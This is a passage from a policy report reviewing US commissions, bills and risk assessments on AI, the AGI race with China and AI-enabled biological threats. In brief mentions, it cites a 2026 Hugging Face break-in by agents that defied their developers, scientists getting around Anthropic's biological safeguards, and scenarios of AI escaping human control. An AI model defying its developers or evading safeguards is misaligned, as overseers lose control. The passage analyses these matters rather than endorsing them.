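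Other commissioners besides Schmidt had ties to companies that might benefit. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all sell cloud computing, and each had a current executive on the commission. Google's was Andrew Moore, who led the commission's work on research and development. The commission recommended cloud computing for researchers and a secure cloud for the Pentagon, and Work told the House that the Pentagon should prioritize buying commercial AI. The Gladstone team's possible reward for its advice, more training contracts, was tiny by comparison.

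The best defense of these appointments is that the government needed people who understood the technology. Clyburn made a similar argument at the 2021 hearing when Representative Chrissy Houlahan asked about conflicts of interest in a proposed reserve of technologists who would move between companies and the government. He said there should be vetting, but that the benefits were worth some of the risks. That is sensible, but the public can't judge the vetting without seeing the disclosures.

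Schmidt's own finances came up only briefly at that hearing. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina complained that a plan for sharing wireless spectrum would benefit Alphabet and other large technology companies. Schmidt replied that he no longer worked at Alphabet but had "a large stock position" in it, and that the company was not benefiting from the plan.

In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into a fund with links to China's AI industry, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. The investment makes his public warnings about China look inconsistent, but it also weakens the theory that he gave them to make money, since tougher American policy could have hurt the fund.

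Congress could have required commissioners to disclose more without excluding people from industry. In a public form for a House committee, Schmidt (2023) reported "numerous investments" and listed several companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. Publishing a similar list for every commissioner in 2019, and noting who had stayed out of which discussions, would have answered much of the criticism.

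### The race with China

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology and war, wrote about six premises that she thought the commissioners had failed to examine, according to *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021). Other critics feared that the commission's promotion of military AI could start an arms race like the nuclear one and that its hostility toward rival countries could make the world less stable, The Batch reported.

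The hearings give some support to the complaint. In 2020 Schmidt summed up the commission's approach as "We want America to win". At a 2021 hearing, Rick Larsen of Washington asked why the United States didn't simply declare that it would lead in AI by 2029, a year before China's target date. No member at that hearing asked the commissioners whether both countries might be safer if they moved more slowly.

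Schmidt also made the race sound closer than the commission's written evidence did. He told Rogers that the United States was slightly ahead and that, according to the report, it could lose its lead "within a few years". But Schmidt and colleagues had written that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued. A legislator who believed the shorter estimate would have had less reason to wait for better tests.

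The commissioners answered their critics by arguing that people can't react quickly enough to stop an automated cyberattack or a swarm of drones, so a country without AI would be defenseless against one that had it. They also wanted crisis talks with rivals and international standards for testing autonomous weapons. Robert Work called the competition one of values because a country that led in AI could spread its way of governing, and he cited Chinese surveillance as a warning.

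This is a good argument for defensive AI but a weaker one for trying to lead in everything. If each country speeds up whenever the other does, neither gets further ahead and both have less time to find faults in their systems. In their testimony, the commissioners didn't consider whether the two countries could agree to limit the pace of development. Such an agreement might have been impossible, but Congress would have benefited from hearing why.

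### Civil liberties and long-term safety

EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) found useful safeguards in the commission's final report, which recommended mandatory risk assessments for federal AI, an independent auditor, a stronger privacy oversight board and a task force to propose legal restrictions. But EPIC said the commission had not proposed any substantive limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact.

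The commission therefore did consider civil liberties, but it was much more specific about spending than about restrictions. In 2020 Schmidt had told the House that face recognition was full of biases incompatible with American rules. A temporary limit on its use by federal agencies would have been an obvious proposal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made a similar complaint about the commission's interim recommendations, accusing the commissioners in a *CAIDP Update* headline of sidestepping American values. The commissioners had just adopted almost all of 80 recommendations, and several of the references to ethics came in a discussion of workforce training.

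The commission gave even less attention to long-term safety. The Future of Life Institute and its partners had praised the commission's papers on the COVID-19 pandemic but wanted its main work to cover pandemic preparedness and other unconventional dangers. The commissioners did tell Congress to make biosecurity a top priority, but they gave less attention to AI that might escape human control, which they considered a distant problem. At the 2021 hearing, Ro Khanna of California asked how people would keep control of defense decisions. Work answered with the Pentagon's rules for weapons, which govern what commanders may delegate to a machine but do not cover what developers should do if they lose control of one.

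### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Four days after the commission dissolved, Schmidt announced a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue making recommendations on AI and national competitiveness. Its board included Work and two other former national security officials (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Bajraktari also joined the project, which a Schmidt family fund paid for. EPIC called the project a "privatized version" of the commission and objected to a blog post in which it had linked protective AI regulation to "virtue signaling".

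The new group could keep promoting the commission's unfinished proposals, but as a private organization it did not have to open its meetings or answer records requests. It still reached Congress through Schmidt, who appeared before a House committee as its chair in March 2023, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), a biography for a House hearing two years later, gives him the same title.

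## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project and later moves to study AGI

The USCC shares the NSCAI's worry about losing to China. Congress asks it to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 commissioners. For example, ChinaTalk reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appointed his former national security adviser Michael Kuiken, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Leland Miller, who co-founded a firm that collects data on China's economy.

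### How the commission makes its report

In 2024 the commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings, according to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They also traveled to Taiwan and Japan, visited three U.S. military commands and received briefings from intelligence agencies, foreign officials and outside experts. A staff of about 20 did much of the research. Some briefings were classified, and the commissioners can put what they learn from them in a secret annex. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

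The USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), one of the six hearings, supplied material for a chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Luong (2024), an analyst at the research center CSET, testified about who invests in Chinese AI and which institutions drive its commercial development. The commissioners later cited a finding by her and two colleagues that most of the Chinese government's investment funds for strategic industries fall short of their goals. Such testimony helps in judging China's AI industry, but it doesn't show whether China is trying to build AGI.

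### The recommendation

In November 2024 the USCC urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, listing this first among the ten recommendations it considered most important. The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), along with two specific actions for Congress.

One was to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something expensive for the government. Multiyear contracts reduce this risk.

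The other was to have the defense secretary assign a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. This is the highest rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that put urgent defense orders ahead of other business. If the AGI program and an online retailer wanted the same batch of chips, the supplier would have to serve the program first. The system gets its authority from the Defense Production Act, which the Gladstone team had hoped a president could use to restrict the frontier labs.

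The commissioners did not give a budget, a deadline or a lead agency. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that they had left the details to the executive branch, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but the government owned the bombs and ran the moon landings. The commissioners did not say whether the government or a contractor would own the finished AGI, or who would decide how to use it.

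The definition of AGI was also a problem. The commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled the best mathematicians would meet the first half of this definition but fail the second. An official deciding whether a contractor had delivered AGI would need to know which standard to apply.

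### The evidence for a Chinese race

Jacob Helberg, who had co-chaired the technology hearing, told Reuters when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics soon noticed that the nearly 800-page report contained no evidence for this. AGI comes up only in the recommendation.

The technology chapter does have a lot of evidence about ordinary competition in AI, and most of it shows the United States ahead. One estimate put Chinese companies about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. American companies also had more computing power. Engineers and industry insiders thought Chinese generative AI trailed by at least a year, and Alibaba's chairman said it trailed by at least two.

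China was closing the gap with the United States in some respects. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the world's top AI researchers who worked in China rose from under 3% to 12%, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. By June 2024, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by certain measures. These gains are good reasons for the United States to protect its lead, but they do not show that China was running a crash program to build AGI.

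Some of the commission's own evidence suggests that China was not running a crash program to build AGI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and the head of one of them, Baidu, complained that having so many was a waste of computing power. A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few places, as the United States concentrated its uranium in the 1940s. China's censors also required companies to test their models on tens of thousands of questions to make sure the answers were politically safe, which would be an odd requirement if the government saw itself in an urgent race.

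The Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is weak evidence about whether China is pursuing AGI. Its target for the core AI industry was one trillion yuan, or about $140 billion at the exchange rate the commissioners used, which suggests industrial policy more than an attempt to surpass human intelligence. But by 2024 the plan was seven years old, and ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations of AI.

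The commissioners could have made a better case by citing Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a July 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal. This was a private company's goal rather than a national program, although the Chinese government could make it one.

Later testimony has not supported Helberg. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of industry constraints. If a chip shortage is one of those constraints, Chinese companies might join the race to AGI once they have more chips.

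The commissioners may have seen secret evidence, but Kuiken's later account of how he persuaded his colleagues does not mention any, and a legislator who relied on the public report could not have evaluated it.

Critics compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. It turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a little unfair, since the commissioners wrote that the United States was ahead in AI. The critics made a stronger argument when they warned that a public call for a race might start one, since Chinese officials who read that Congress should fund a Manhattan Project would have a new reason to fund their own.

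The chapter also contains some basic mistakes. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors don't make the recommendation wrong, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge read the draft carefully, which is worrying in a report whose main proposal was to build the most powerful technology in the world.

### Nothing on safety

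The recommendation contains no safety measures, such as tests, research on controlling AGI, or conditions for stopping the program. It also does not mention protecting the finished system from theft, although Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the first American one. Another recommendation in the chapter would have helped a little against theft by keeping investors based in China off the boards of companies in strategic technologies.

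Elsewhere in the chapter, the commissioners reported that experts in both countries feared AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions, and that an enemy might corrupt the data a military system learns from. In a short passage on diplomacy, they noted that China had attended an AI safety summit in Britain in 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. They considered this "surface-level engagement" because China had made few firm commitments on military AI.

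One of the commissioners' examples was that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American request to promise that humans would control nuclear weapons. The commissioners stopped updating the report on October 11, so it did not include the agreement Biden and Xi reached on that principle three days before its publication. The agreement showed that China would sometimes accept a limit on military AI.

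The commission's mandate helps explain the omission, since Congress had asked it about the dangers of dealing with China, not the dangers of AI. But a recommendation to build AGI raises wider questions than a recommendation for a tariff, and the commissioners could have advised Congress to get a safety assessment from someone else first.

### The commissioners' defense

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, defended the proposal in February 2025. Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". When the interviewer asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He acknowledged there would be risks "along the way" and said people would have to discuss them.

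This is a good answer to the question of which government should have AGI, but the interviewer had asked whether any government could control it. If nobody can, it doesn't matter much who builds it first. Even if someone can, the value of being first depends on how long the lead lasts, which the commissioners did not estimate. A lead of several years might let the United States set the terms for everyone else, but a three-month lead might only reduce the time for testing.

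Schriver was asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. He said that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules and that he would worry more if the country were complacent while China surged ahead.

The interview took place two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems about as well as one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues when he proposed the AGI program to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. Schriver called the timing of the news helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

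R1 supported Kuiken's point about surprise, since a gap of four months was much smaller than the one or two years in the commission's report. Kuiken's argument also shows that the proposal was a precaution, which is easier to defend than Helberg's claim because a country can reasonably prepare for a race that its rival may not have entered. But this reasoning puts no limit on how fast to move, because a lack of evidence about China becomes another reason to hurry.

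DeepSeek's success was also an argument against the plan. The company had nearly caught up with its American competitors using far less computing power, and it published R1's weights. If rivals can catch up that easily, spending a fortune to reach AGI first may give the United States a lead of only a few months.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency that would combine export controls, sanctions enforcement and technology monitoring, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Another high-priority recommendation dealt with the race in advanced technologies, including AI, but the commissioners put it in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it repeated the call for an AGI program.

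The public part of the report still used the language of a race. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners as writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". That claim is easier to support for quantum computers, which could break some widely used codes, than for AI.

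In March 2026 a paper by the USCC's research working group described how China could gain an advantage in using AI for manufacturing even if the United States built AGI first. Chinese companies release open models that need less computing power to use, factories adopt them, and the factories produce data that can improve the next models. Controls on training compute might therefore fail to prevent this advantage.

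By November 2026 Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. The report they released that month had 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes several on AI:

- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a temporary authorization before Americans could use them for certain purposes, such as running critical infrastructure or handling sensitive personal data.
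- Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.
- A national data initiative would coordinate how federal agencies manage their data.

Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program. Like the DX rating, the chip proposal would give American AI projects first claim on scarce hardware. But it would do so by limiting sales to a rival, and it would be useful whether or not anyone was close to AGI.

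### Congress asks the Pentagon to study AGI

In 2025 a Senate bill proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Defense Department. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation. Its members would include the vice chiefs of the armed services and the Pentagon's senior officials for research, intelligence, purchasing and AI.

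The committee would forecast how AI might develop into AGI, assess adversaries' progress toward it, and study what AGI would mean for the armed forces. It would also write a strategy for adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails, and another for countering an adversary's AGI. The Pentagon would have to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of the report would be public, and the committee would expire at the end of 2027.

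Congress included a version of this proposal in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The law renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and widened its subject to AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It kept the deadlines of April 2026 and January 2027. Under the new wording, the committee can study a dangerous system without first agreeing that it is AGI.

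There is no good evidence that the USCC's recommendation led to this law. The summary of the Senate bill mentions neither the commission nor a Manhattan Project, and legislators had other reasons to be interested in AGI by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's success and Mark Beall's testimony to the House. The bill is also much narrower than the recommendation. The committee's job is to plan, not to build AGI, though it may consider loans or purchase commitments as ways to pay for adopting AGI, which resembles the commission's idea of long-term contracts.

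### Tracking China's progress

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more detailed mandate for the next defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Staff would run war games about AGI, plan the government's response to a crisis, and find ways to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, perhaps by borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets.

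A separate team would monitor efforts by China and other adversaries to develop AGI for military and intelligence use. It would have access to secret intelligence, write a classified assessment at least once a year, and keep a database of China's military AI programs and the people who run them. The USCC's 2024 report lacked this kind of evidence. The team would also look for ways to avoid or reduce the dangers of the competition, something the commissioners had not recommended.

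Harrigan's amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The USCC's definition requires human-level ability at every cognitive task, and the Senate bill's requires it at "most" of them. Harrigan's definition is the most useful of the three for a defense department because it focuses on abilities that could cause great harm.

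The initiative would also assess whether the Pentagon should run its own highly secure project to build AGI. This comes closer to the USCC's proposal than anything in the Senate bill, but the initiative would only study the idea. The questions about security, espionage and chain of command are even closer to those in Harris and Harris's 2025 report on a superintelligence project, though the amendment credits neither source.

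Harrigan's amendment would require the Pentagon to deliver a first report within 180 days of the law's enactment, a second within 180 days after that, and one every year from then on. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and generals and admirals would take courses covering AI safety and control. Before an amendment to a defense bill can become law, the House Rules Committee must allow a vote on it, the House must adopt it, and the Senate must agree to it.

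## Risk assessments of AI and mass-casualty weapons written for federal agencies

A study of AI's dangers that Congress had ordered was already public when the USCC urged Congress to race to AGI in November 2024. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the defense law enacted in December 2022, required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess threats to human civilization. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to two more studies, on biological and chemical weapons. All three studies relied mainly on existing research and consultations with specialists. They were much calmer in tone than the Gladstone report, although they drew on nearly the same evidence about AI.

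### RAND's comparison of six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research center that RAND runs for the department. The act named six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the act defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It defined global catastrophic risk more broadly, to include events that would seriously set back civilization.

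*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers hazards over the next 30 years. It summarizes unclassified studies found through keyword searches of research databases. It assesses how each hazard might come about, how many people it could kill, and how badly it could damage ecosystems, governments, economies and people's control over their own lives. By this standard, a disaster that killed few people but brought down governments could be catastrophic.

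| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of space |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear signs of past eruptions, but limited ability to predict the next |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
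| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | Growing, though better medicine could make outbreaks less severe | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |

The figures for asteroids and volcanoes come from a long record of past events. If a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, the chance of an eruption in the next 30 is roughly 30 ÷ 15,000, or 0.2%. For the asteroid it is 30 ÷ 10,000,000, or three in a million. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no past rate to use. Unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI also depends on what developers, users and governments decide to do.

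Willis and colleagues gave no probability of their own for AI because they doubted that even a structured survey of experts would help with something so new, and they thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would be more misleading than informative. These are good reasons not to invent a number, but FEMA still has to divide its time among the six hazards, and an official could easily misread "deeply uncertain" as "unlikely". Willis and colleagues warned in a footnote that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability.

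They did report other people's estimates. In surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2022, machine learning researchers put the chance that advanced AI would eventually have an extremely bad effect on humanity at between 2% and 5%. In another study, 80 participants estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, about 25 times the figure for a supervolcano. Only 32 of them had expertise in AI, and many had studied existential risk, so they may have been unusually worried, like Gladstone's interviewees.

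### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

AI can do damage only by acting through something else, unlike an asteroid, which does its damage by hitting the Earth. Willis and colleagues compared AI to "pouring gas on a fire". Malicious people could use it to plan an attack, or an AI system could affect something important, such as a power grid, in ways its users did not intend.

They applied this idea to nuclear war. The least likely of their scenarios was a badly designed system launching a weapon by itself. They thought it much more likely that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would believe it. A government might also strike first because it overestimated AI's ability to find its enemy's missiles. For the economy, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software, and imagined AI causing larger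 losses before anyone could step in.

Still, they found inadequate evidence that AI would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. They were more dismissive of the idea that AI might take control from humans. They saw "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in that time, and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

This part of the assessment is the least convincing. The footnote for "no compelling evidence" cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper arguing that sudden jumps in models' abilities may result from how researchers measure them. Neither is a forecast of AI's abilities in the 2050s, and a system that improved smoothly could still become dangerous. Willis and colleagues also called existing AI "narrow", meaning limited to one kind of task, a page after describing large language models as general-purpose.

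They were also inconsistent about the trend. They wrote that they could not determine with any confidence how the risk from AI would change over the next decade, but listed it as increasing in the accompanying table.

They listed a pause in AI development until safety protocols existed among the possible remedies, but did not recommend one. They recommended more federally funded research, more international cooperation, and plans for hazards where there was enough evidence to support planning. They offered no ideas for recovering from an AI catastrophe because nobody knew what form it would take.

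The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provided some of the evidence that was missing in 2024. It did far too little damage to show that AI could take control from humans within 30 years, but agents that defy their developers are no longer only hypothetical.

### Homeland Security's report on chemical and biological weapons

Biden's order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how it could help stop them. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes this as one of the order's two studies of AI and biological risk. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report after consulting other agencies, universities and companies, according to the Department of Homeland Security (2024). The 24-page report was about a tenth the length of the Gladstone plan.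 The office finished it in late April 2024, and it became public on June 21, according to MeriTalk.

The main conclusion was that AI could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the office as warning that gaps in existing safety rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely. An attacker would still need a laboratory, but the office worried that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might make that less of an obstacle.

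None of the press accounts gives a probability or estimates how much AI would help. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the office acknowledged that some chemical and biological models of the time failed often and made things up. It expected later models to be more accurate, but AI experts told Axios that some of the errors might be hard to fix.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the report was mostly about chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those fields and the Energy Department was writing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. She said the research had left her "more sanguine", partly because AI was at an early stage, its developers were cooperating, and making such weapons remained hard. The Gladstone team also studied AI at this early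 stage but feared it would soon advance too far for the government to catch up.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists the main proposals:

- keeping the most sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases on which AI could train
- standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers
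- guidance on how to release model weights and source code
- identity checks on customers for high-risk tools and services
- legal protection for people who report dangers

Callahan did not ask for new laws, though she said the last proposal might need one. She was also more concerned about a model's training data than about whether its weights were open. The Gladstone report expressed much more concern about open weights. The two concerns are hard to separate, because someone who has a model's weights can train it further on data that the developer left out.

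The recommendations were not binding. The office planned to pursue them through groups led by the White House, but nine months after the office finished the report, President Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

### The National Academies' panel

The same order led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by a panel of outside specialists. At a briefing in June 2024, officials from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House science office asked the panel for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The panel reviewed research and heard from experts at three public meetings between August and October. It did not see classified information, and the National Academies stated that the study was "not intended to be a threat assessment", so the study could show what AI tools could do but not who was trying to misuse them.

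The panel also left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as possible assistants for using other software. It studied tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The narrower scope made the study more precise, but it also means the findings aren't evidence that chatbots can't help a terrorist.

Panel members examined three harmful uses, from the simplest to the most complex:

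- Designing toxins. Existing tools could already do this, but the panel expected any harm to be local, because toxins don't spread from person to person.
- Making an existing pathogen more dangerous. Tools might predict a few relevant features, but they lacked enough data and could not model the full complexity of an infection.
- Designing a new virus from scratch. No tool could do this, and the panel knew of no dataset that could teach one to. It considered this the ability that would add most to the risk of a pandemic.

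AI helped most with ideas and designs. Someone still had to make the designed organism and test whether it worked, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. One panel member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

The panel's most useful proposal was an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should trigger a closer look. Biological AI depends on data, so a new dataset can be an early sign of new abilities. AlphaFold, for example, learned from the known structures of about 200,000 proteins. If researchers assembled an equally good dataset on how viruses cause disease, officials would start testing what models could learn from it.

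One of the panel's triggers for a risk assessment was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. Six months after the study came out, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. With a success rate of about 5%, the method is not very predictable. The viruses also can't infect people, and the AI did not start entirely from scratch, because the researchers used a well-known natural virus as a guide. But the result is close enough to the trigger to justify the assessment, and the finding that no tool could design a virus is now out of date.

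The panel's point about laboratory work has held up better, at least for beginners. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virus research. About 5% of those who could use chatbots completed the main tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later models might help more, and the trial doesn't show how much they could help someone with training.

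The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, describes two newer concerns. The first is a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, that companies selling made-to-order DNA may not recognize some dangerous sequences designed by AI. The panel had raised the same possibility for toxins. The second is Anthropic's report in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The incident shows that the safeguards can fail, but it isn't evidence that terrorists have benefited.

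### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology through the defense law for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Todd Young, one of the four senators behind the Senate's AI roadmap, chaired the commission. The commissioners and their staff held more than 1,800 consultations and reviewed public and classified material.

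The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wrote in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) that AI was helping to turn biology from a science of discovery into one of design, and that research that had taken months or years could now take a weekend. The commissioners predicted a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and warned that the United States would never catch up if China reached it first. They wanted the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment.

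The warning about never catching up is hard to reconcile with the commission's own account of China, which it said had started far behind and was now pulling ahead in key areas. The commissioners also saw "every reason to believe" that the Chinese Communist Party would weaponize biotechnology. They cited its use of genetic data to track Uyghurs, which is evidence of repression but not of a plan to use AI to make pathogens. In their executive summary, they raised the possibility of an attack with engineered pathogens but did not estimate how likely it was.

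The commission's plan addressed safety, unlike the USCC's proposal for AGI. One of the commission's main recommendations was for Congress to direct the executive branch to promote "safe, secure, and responsible" research. The commissioners also supported working with China "where prudent" on standards to prevent accidents and misuse.

### Why the reviews sound milder than Gladstone

The Gladstone team and Willis and colleagues at RAND finished their work in the same year and agreed that there was little direct evidence about the dangers of advanced AI. RAND recommended research to reduce that uncertainty, while Gladstone wanted limits on AI before the uncertainty was resolved.

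A reviewer assesses current knowledge, while the Gladstone plan examined what would happen if models kept improving and the labs' security did not. The two approaches can produce statements that sound contradictory but are both true. In March 2025, for example, it was fair to summarize the evidence by saying that no tool could design a virus, and also by saying that one might soon be able to.

A literature review also tends to be out of date when it appears, because research takes time to publish. It omits what people don't publish, such as the warnings that company lawyers reportedly kept out of some researchers' papers.

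Arguing from future capability also has a serious weakness. Someone who expects models to become dangerous can dismiss every reassuring test as premature, so it is hard to say what evidence would change their mind. A reviewer can be equally stubborn by demanding proof that only a disaster could supply. The panel's if-then strategy avoids both problems by deciding in advance what would count as a warning. It works only if someone watches for the warning and acts quickly, since the virus designs appeared six months after the panel published its triggers.

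Reviewers sometimes go beyond present evidence and make forecasts. Willis and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that AI could take control within 30 years, a judgment about the future for which their literature search gave them little basis. Callahan's optimism was also partly a forecast, because it assumed the government would use its early start.

Some analysts who work on biological weapons are closer to Gladstone in tone. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that the barriers to bioterrorism are already falling and will fall faster because of AI. It quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which acknowledged that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. This was also one of the concerns behind Biden's order, which the Trump administration revoked.

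### Hearings, bills and screening rules

The biotechnology commission's influence on Congress is the easiest to trace. In September 2026 the House Science Committee questioned the Energy Department and two research agencies about biotechnology and its security risks, including its convergence with AI, according to the committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. Legis1 reports that the committee asked whether agencies had carried out the commission's recommendations and what new powers they might need. The committee scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and national security for September 16.

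Another House subcommittee had held a hearing on AI and biology on December 17, 2025. Its chairman, John Joyce, a doctor and Pennsylvania Republican, said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*). The senior Democrat, Yvette Clarke of New York, accused the administration of leaving the country less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether natural or "created by Artificial Intelligence" (Clarke, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Preparations such as vaccines and disease monitoring would help against both natural and engineered viruses, so Congress could fund them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

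Several Senate bills address some of the same issues as the studies. The Congressional Research Service describes one that would have NIST set standards for making biological data usable by AI. Both the panel and the commission had wanted the government to improve the usability of this data. Another bill would guard against unintended use of AI to develop chemical and biological threats, and a third would add engineered biology to the next national assessment of biological dangers. The Congressional Research Service does not link these bills to any of the four studies.

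The executive branch has done more. A policy issued in July 2026 restricts dangerous research on pathogens, including work that begins with a computer design. It covers purely computational research only if a country or organization of concern takes part. On November 5 the White House required everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy made-to-order DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the sequence. The rule applies at the point where a design becomes a physical object, which the National Academies had identified as an important checkpoint. It regulates DNA companies and their customers, not AI developers.

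The rule does not cover buyers without federal funding. Earlier in 2026, a group of researchers, biotechnology companies and AI companies asked Congress to require screening, but by mid-November the country still had no single federal law on biosecurity.

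## Government tests of AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, gives AI models tasks and measures how they perform, whereas RAND and the National Academies judged AI mostly from other people's research. Members of Congress from both parties have cited CAISI's results when writing about Chinese AI.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

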